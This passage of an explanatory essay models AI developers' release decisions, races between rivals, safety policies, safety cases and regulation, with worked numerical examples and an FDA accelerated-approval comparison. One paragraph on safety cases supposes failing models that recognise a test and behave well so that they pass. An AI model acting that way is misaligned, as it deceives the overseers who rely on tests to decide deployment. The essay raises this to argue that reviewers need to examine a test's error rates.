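Skipping a test isn't always a sign of bad incentives, though. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm can release its technology now or first spend a period running a test that has no false alarms. Release reveals within a period whether the technology is safe, and the firm can then withdraw it. If the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first, the firm has no reason to run a test that detects less than 47 percent of unsafe technologies. It releases at once or not at all, and a planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would use the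 same cut-off.

### What holding back achieves when a rival may deploy

Now suppose that the developer bears the whole loss again, but a rival will deploy an equally risky model with probability 70 percent even if the developer holds back. Assume that the two models either both work or both fail, that two failures would do no more harm than one, and that the developer's gain doesn't depend on the rival. If alignment fails, holding back then averts the loss only 30 percent of the time. The loss that the developer can prevent is 27 instead of 90:

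rival-adjusted break-even probability = 10 / (10 + 27) = 27 percent

value of the test = 0.08 × 0.6 × 27 − 0.92 = 0.38

These figures depend heavily on whether the models fail together. Using Choi and colleagues' measure of correlation, a developer with an 8 percent prior gets:

| Correlation between the two models' failures | Chance that the rival causes the loss anyway, if the developer's model would fail | Break-even probability | Value of the test |
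| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 15.7% | 1.77 |
| 1 | 70% | 27.0% | 0.38 |

If the two models' risks are independent, the rival should hardly affect the decision to release, because its model will probably work even if the developer's would have failed. If each failure would cause a separate loss, the rival shouldn't affect the decision at all. So before citing a rival as a reason to release, a developer should show that the rival's model is likely to have the same fault.

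The argument that someone else will release the model anyway applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If the rival's model would serve the public just as well, the developer's own release adds only 30 percent of the gain, or 3, and the break-even probability is 3 / (3 + 27), or 10 percent again. The 27 percent threshold is right for a developer that cares who gets the customers, but not for the public, who can use either model.

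The rival's 70 percent probability of deploying may depend on what the developer does. If holding back and publishing the reasons lowered it to 20 percent, a hold would avert 80 percent of the loss, the break-even probability would fall to 12.2 percent, and the test would be worth 2.54. If the developer bears only a fifth of the loss and the rival's probability stays at 70 percent, the break-even probability is 65 percent, and almost no realistic test could stop a release.

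### Why both sides may race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human intellectual work. Let π be the probability that it is aligned, V its value, I the cost of deploying it and D the loss to each player if it fails. The player who comes second gets a share S of the value:

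value of going first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

value of coming second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. With a 92 percent chance of alignment, a loss of 90, a cost of 1 and nothing for second place, each player would rather go first if V is above 1.09. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 8.9. Between these two values, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", both players race to take a gamble that loses on average. Raising the loss to 990 raises the upper limit to 87 but doesn't change the lower one.

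The loss cancels because Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of failure. This is the earlier example with the rival's probability of deploying raised from 70 to 100 percent. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, covers the case where the other side pauses. Building then creates a risk that nobody would otherwise run, so neither side gains by breaking a mutual pause if the probability of failure is above the ordinary break-even point. In the essay's example, failure is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the break-even point is 10 percent, as in the main example here.

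Both results are correct under their own assumptions. Tan makes the same point about a two-player model from RAND, in which restraint can be stable if the loss is large enough. He says that model describes players who have not started racing, while his describes players who are already racing.

A stable pause may still be hard to reach. Suppose the probability of failure is 12 percent, losing to a rival whose AI works is worth −10, and two players who both build have equal chances of winning. Each side is then better off pausing only if it believes the other has less than an 18.5 percent chance of building.

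The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, have described themselves in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both as saying in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

Even a small advantage from being first can start a race between firms that would both prefer to wait. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two firms in Choi and colleagues' model each have an AI model with an independent 8 percent chance of being unsafe. A sole supplier earns 10 per period from a safe model and loses 120 from an unsafe one. Releasing now has an expected value of −0.4, and a test lasting one period would reveal the truth, so the firms should wait. But if the first firm to release a safe model keeps 60 percent of the market instead of half, that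 advantage is worth about 0.76, more than the 0.4 expected loss from releasing now. Both firms therefore release immediately, share the market equally, and each end up 0.2 worse off than if both had waited.

Competition can also delay release. If two firms' models are likely to share the same faults, each firm can learn from the other's release, and both may hold back in the hope that the other goes first. Choi and colleagues find that when tests are imprecise, firms switch from racing to waiting for each other as the probability of failure rises. At still higher risk, each firm runs its test before releasing, as it would if the two coordinated.

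Concern about safety doesn't necessarily slow a race. A developer that puts its own model's risk at 8 percent and its rival's at 12 percent can reduce the expected loss from failure by 0.04 × 90 = 3.6 by deploying first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". With a deployment cost of 1, the developer would deploy even if AGI earned it nothing, and the worse it thinks a failure would be, the more eager it becomes. Two developers can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

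Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys first liable for failures, so that the loss no longer cancels. The other is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the player in second place would need about 47 percent of it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive for speed into impatience, the harm a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Liability addresses the harm and prize-sharing addresses the contest, so neither would do much about impatience.

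### When better safety methods lead to a worse release

A developer that bears a fifth of the loss releases a model only if its chance of failing is below 35.7 percent, so it holds back a model with a 40 percent chance. If a new training method halves that risk to 20 percent, the developer releases the model. Counting everyone's losses, the release is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so people are worse off than before the method existed. If the method had cut the risk to 5 percent, the release would have been worth 5.

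The same can happen when the players differ in how much danger they face already. Suppose a player wants only to survive, faces a yearly risk δ of destruction from other causes, and expects superintelligence to remove that risk if it works. If safety work reduces the risk of deploying at a yearly rate λ, Bostrom's formula for the risk at which to launch becomes:

δ / (δ + λ)

With λ at 10 percent, humanity as a whole might face a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and should wait until the risk of deploying falls to about 1 percent. A government that fears a nuclear attack, and puts its own yearly risk at 1 percent, should deploy once the risk of deploying falls to about 9 percent. If a safety method cut that risk from 12 to 5 percent, this government would deploy immediately, even though everyone else would prefer it to wait.

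Whether the method does harm depends on what the government would have done without it. If the government would have waited until the risk reached 9 percent and then deployed, the method helps, because 5 percent is lower. The method does harm if the extra time would have let others persuade the government to wait longer.

### What developers know about each other

Free information can't harm a single decision-maker who maximises expected value, but it can do harm in a race, because rivals learn it too and respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known example. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.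 If μ is large, ability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

Armstrong and colleagues work out what the teams do in equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams that each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster:

| Importance of ability (μ) | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
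| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When everyone knows everyone's ability, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, so two closely matched teams both take large risks. A team that knows only its own ability takes large risks only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. More teams usually make things worse. With five teams and μ at 4, the risk under full information is 45 percent. Less hostility between the teams always makes the race safer.

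Emery-Xu, Park and Trager doubt that the more capable team always wins, so their model in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* includes chance. If chance matters a lot, cutting corners gains too little to be worth it, and the race is safe whatever the teams know. If chance matters less, the race is most dangerous when each team knows only its own ability, because a team may wrongly fear that it is behind. Public knowledge of abilities is most dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. They also advise against relying on any one model, including theirs.

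These models cover only knowledge about capability, so they don't show that publishing evidence about alignment is dangerous. A developer that publishes a capability score may mainly tell its rivals how far behind they are, but one that reports a fault in a common training method warns them that their own AI models may fail too, which gives them a reason to slow down.

People sometimes race even when the risk falls on themselves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe moves of one step and unsafe moves of one and a half steps, which increased their own risk of a setback. Their attitude to risk didn't fully explain the unsafe choices; their early moves, their opponents' behaviour and fear of falling behind also mattered. A laboratory game is very different from a decision by a company board, but the result suggests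 that making developers bear more of the loss wouldn't entirely stop a race.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance a technology until they stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit from advancing alone. For example, if another month of progress would raise a firm's profit by 3 percent, the firms stop by the time the monthly risk of disaster reaches 3 percent. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, both may race until disaster is certain.

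The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts that its rival is not a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. If it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. In that case, faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that would soon see its rival stop is tempted to wait for that instead of stopping first.

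In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes a risk only when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 5 percent a year if they raced and by 2 percent if they kept pace with safety research. Both firms then do better by keeping pace if racing carries an effective yearly risk above 3 percent. Racing is the equilibrium when the risk is low, either outcome is possible when it is intermediate, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium when it is high.

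The firms in this model care only about their profits, and they would keep pace more readily if they also cared about harm to others. But a long gap between building a capability and deploying it makes cooperation harder, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival sees it. To earn its rivals' trust, a developer would therefore have to disclose its internal models too.

The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a threshold number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above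 or below that threshold.

In their model, a developer also has a selfish reason to commit to caution. If it can convince its rivals that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In the earlier example, the drop in the rival's probability of deploying from 70 to 20 percent represents this response. Rivals have to believe the commitment, though, and a developer can usually gain by breaking it.

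### Evidence promised for after the release

Developers may offer to deploy first and produce the decisive evidence later, but release can make that evidence worth less to them. Suppose a regulator forbids release until a study shows that alignment works. A conclusive study is then worth 9.2 to the developer, which earns nothing without it. If the regulator allows release first, the study can only help the developer avoid some of its own losses. If half the loss is recoverable and the developer bears a fifth of it, the study is worth 0.08 × 0.5 × 18 = 0.72 to the developer. The developer would therefore fund a study costing 1 before release but not after, even though the study would be worth 3.6 to everyone together after release.

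The United States has had a similar arrangement for drugs since 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate measure, such as a tumour shrinking, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

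In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Recent approvals will always have unfinished trials, but that doesn't explain the missed dates. Once a drug is approved, the company has less reason to hurry, and it may also struggle to recruit patients who can get the drug from their doctor.

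In a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. Trials had confirmed a benefit in survival or quality of life for 20 of them, or 43 percent. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, some of them again based on surrogate measures. The 26 uses without a confirmed benefit may still have helped patients, because some trials were still running and others measured something else.

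Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In terms of the earlier calculations, the correction came four years after the late evidence.

In December 2022 Congress changed the law so that the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must also report on progress about every six months, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. The trial requirement lets the FDA make companies start producing the evidence while they still need its approval. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer to have monitoring, comparison groups and a stopping rule in place before release.

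The comparison has limits. A patient with a fatal cancer may reasonably accept an unproven drug, whereas many people exposed to an AI failure would never have agreed to the risk. Ordinary use of an AI model also produces some evidence, which a drug on sale does much less reliably. But somebody still has to collect that evidence and act on it, and the developer has less reason to do so once the model is earning money.

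### Deciding in advance what will stop a model

A developer can try to bind itself before it knows what the evidence will be. Many have published frontier safety policies, which set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. They typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it. They also allow the developer to revise the policy.

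That last provision is their main weakness. Suppose the developer that bears a fifth of the loss has promised to hold back any model that the test flags. After a flag, releasing the model is worth 10 − 0.343 × 28 = 0.40 to the developer and −24.3 to everyone together. A penalty of just over 0.4, perhaps in lost reputation, would be enough to make the developer keep the promise. Competition makes the promise harder to keep after a flag, when it is most needed. If there is a 70 percent chance that a rival will deploy a model with the same fault, the developer gains 4.7 by breaking the promise, and the penalty has to be nearly twelve times as large.

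Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer that is sure its rivals will continue would reach roughly the same policy using the rival-adjusted calculation. But the change also gives those rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which makes them more likely to continue.

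OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys models with "High" capability in certain dangerous areas, and also during development for "Critical" models, according to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026, sixteen months after publishing the update, the company was rewriting its safety rules because they were out of date.

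Some of the new rules are much more specific. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that if monitoring suggests a model has broken a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is good because uncertainty leads to a pause instead of a debate, and a false alarm does little harm because the pause can be short. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

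OpenAI has since extended this approach to larger decisions through safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting, and safety-critical industries have long used them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring one before a developer continues training a frontier model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought implementing it in full would be a great improvement. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release.

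When a safety case is required, a developer with weak evidence stops unless somebody can argue convincingly that the risk is low. Otherwise, it would continue unless somebody found a fault. Suppose the standard is a probability of failure below 5 percent. A model with an 8 percent prior probability of failure can't go ahead untested, but it can if it passes a test that lowers the probability to 3.7 percent. However, if half of the failing models that the test would otherwise flag recognise the test and behave well, the true probability after a pass is 6.3 percent and the safety case is wrong. The reviewers therefore need to examine the test's error rates as closely as its result.

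Reviews also need to be independent. OpenAI's reviews may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Outsiders can find problems that such a process misses. According to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems after the company resumed frontier training in October. OpenAI had been searching for such weaknesses itself.

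### Binding rules and discretion

The main argument for binding rules is that they apply to rivals too. If a law holds back every model that a test flags, a developer that obeys it no longer has to fear that a competitor will release a model with the same fault. Holding back a flagged model then averts 90 again, up from 27, which raises the value of the test from 0.38 back to 3.40. A law also provides the penalty that a voluntary promise lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and finds limited evidence that voluntary measures work over the long term.

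This helps explain why a company might ask for regulation of its own products. Bueno de Mesquita has said that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In September 2026, Lehane called on behalf of OpenAI for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a model can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Critics have warned that such rules could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The same law could both reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety and protect those companies, so its details matter more than who supports it.

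The best argument for discretion is that nobody can write down in advance what every piece of evidence will mean. OpenAI's rules went out of date in little more than a year, and a law would be slower to change. A developer can also use its discretion cautiously, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

However, discretion has to be quite accurate to improve on a simple rule. Of 1,000 models in the example, the test flags 92 sound ones and 48 failing ones. Suppose experts review the flagged models and release those they think are sound. If they release half of the sound models and a tenth of the failing ones, the review gains 0.46 and loses 0.43, a net gain of only 0.03. If they release a fifth of the failing ones instead, the loss rises to 0.86 and the simple rule would have been better. To improve on the rule, the experts must be at least 4.7 times as likely to release a sound model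 as a failing one, even before allowing for commercial pressure on their judgment.

A law could fix who decides, what evidence they must see and what happens if it is missing, and leave the technical standards to a body that can revise them. That would answer much of the objection that rules go out of date. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body for early 2027, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If it covers only its founders, each of them will still have to estimate how likely an outside developer is to deploy a model with the same fault.
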